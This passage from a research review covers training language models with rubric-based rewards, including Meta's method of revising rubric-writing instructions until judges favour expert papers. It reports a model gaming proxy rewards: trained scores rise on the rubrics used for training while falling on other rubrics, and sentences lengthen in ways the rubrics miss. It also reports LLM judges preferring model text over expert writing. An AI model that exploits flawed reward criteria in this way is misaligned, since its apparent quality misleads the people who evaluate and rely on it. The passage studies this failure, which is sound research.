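where G measures how strongly the model's parameters affect its responses. If the missing criteria have a total weight of 8 and the method finds those worth 5, the limit on the error falls by 5/8. This assumes that the new criteria and their weights are right, which a model's comparison of two responses can't guarantee.

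The table shows how often each trained model's answers beat those of a fixed comparison model.

| Reward used in training | AlpacaEval | Adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% |
| Rating without a rubric | 42.2% | 26.9% | 51.0% |
| Generated rubrics | 39.5% | 28.2% | 51.5% |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% |
| Human-written rubrics and a fixed list of general criteria | 44.4% | 30.3% | 53.8% |
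| Human-written rubrics and criteria added from single responses | 48.1% | 29.4% | 51.1% |
| Human-written rubrics and criteria added from pairs | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% |

Adding criteria drawn from pairs of responses raised the AlpacaEval result from 46.4% to 55.0%, and worked better than drawing them from one response at a time. But adjusting for length removes most of the apparent progress. Human-written rubrics seemed to improve the original model by 16 points, but made no difference after the adjustment. With the added criteria, the adjusted gain over the original model was about two points. It was about three points for a variant that always compared the current model with the original.

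The new criteria supplemented human-written rubrics, so these results don't show whether the method can repair a generated rubric. The model trained with generated rubrics did worse than the one trained with human-written rubrics on seven of the study's nine measures.

### Learning criteria from expert writing

The studies so far rely on rubrics to recognize a good response. Researchers at Meta instead began with writing they assumed was good and changed the criteria until a judge preferred that writing. They first published the work in September 2026, and *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

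In one experiment, one section, such as the introduction, was removed from each of a set of published computer science papers, and GPT-5.6 or Opus 4.8 wrote a replacement of about the same length. When the same models judged the original against the replacement, they preferred the replacement in 63.5–84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When GPT-5.6 generated a rubric for each section, the replacement scored higher every time.

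*Aligning Autoresearch* didn't have independent experts compare the two versions, so the judges' preference isn't proof of a mistake. *LitReview Arena* (2026) includes such a comparison for literature reviews, and its experts ranked human drafts first. For overall usefulness, however, an automated judge gave the human drafts an Elo rating of 310 and GPT-5.2's drafts 2,490, a gap so large that the judge would almost never prefer the human draft.

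#### How the criteria changed

Meta's researchers didn't edit individual criteria. They revised the instructions that a model follows when it writes a rubric for each section:

1. A model uses the current instructions to write rubrics for a set of papers, and a judge scores the original and model-written sections.
2. An optimizer model sees the average difference in score and the cases in which the model-written section won.
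3. It proposes new instructions that should favour the experts for real differences in quality, and not for superficial signs that a person wrote the text.
4. After several rounds, the researchers keep the best version. A limit on length prevents the instructions from accumulating requirements.

The first rubrics listed each paper's claims, methods and results, so they rewarded sections that summarized the whole paper and penalized experts for deliberately leaving things out. The revised rubrics reward a section for serving its own purpose, selecting what matters and being economical. On five papers that the optimizer hadn't seen, the experts' original sections scored 4.2 points below the model-written ones under the first rubrics and 2.8 points above them under the revised rubrics.

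The better criteria were also less specific. The researchers describe them as a small set that changes little from paper to paper, so they are closer to task-type criteria than to prompt-specific ones. Prompt-specific facts made poor criteria here because part of an expert's skill was choosing which ones to leave out.

One test suggests that rubrics that favour expert writing respond to quality, though they could also be detecting human authorship. The original sections outscored GPT-5.6's by 1.39 points for papers rated as well written, 0.95 for average ones and 0.37 for poorly written ones.

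#### Training on the revised criteria

The researchers used the new rubrics to train Qwen3.5-27B, then looked for new differences between its writing and the experts'. Scores are relative to the human original, which is scored as 10.

| Paper-writing model | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After training on the first rubrics | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
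| After training on the first and second | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |

The first round of training raised the model's score on the rubrics it used but sharply lowered its score on the second set. Judged by the first rubrics alone, the model seemed to write better than the experts. The third set is the best of the three for measuring progress because it wasn't used in training, although it was produced by the same method as the others.

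Training also changed style in ways the criteria did not detect. In a separate experiment on stories, the rubric score rose from 2.8 to 8.2 while the average sentence grew from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 for the human authors. When the researchers added a program that rewarded human-like sentence lengths, punctuation and paragraphs, the average sentence fell to 20 words and the rubric score stayed at 8.2.

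Results were weaker for Wikipedia articles, where the score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9 without this training. The researchers partly blame the judge used in training. Good criteria don't make up for a weak judge, since Qwen3.5-27B still scored model-written stories and Wikipedia sections above the human ones when it applied the revised rubrics itself.

Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) points out that the human evidence for the whole method consists of 38 judgments. In blind comparisons, the researchers preferred the trained model to the untrained one 16 times to 2 on sections of their own papers, and 19 times to 1 on stories. These results are very unlikely to be due to chance, but the judges had designed the method and knew what kind of writing it was meant to produce. They also compared the trained model only with its untrained version. No one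 has tested whether readers would prefer its writing to an expert's.
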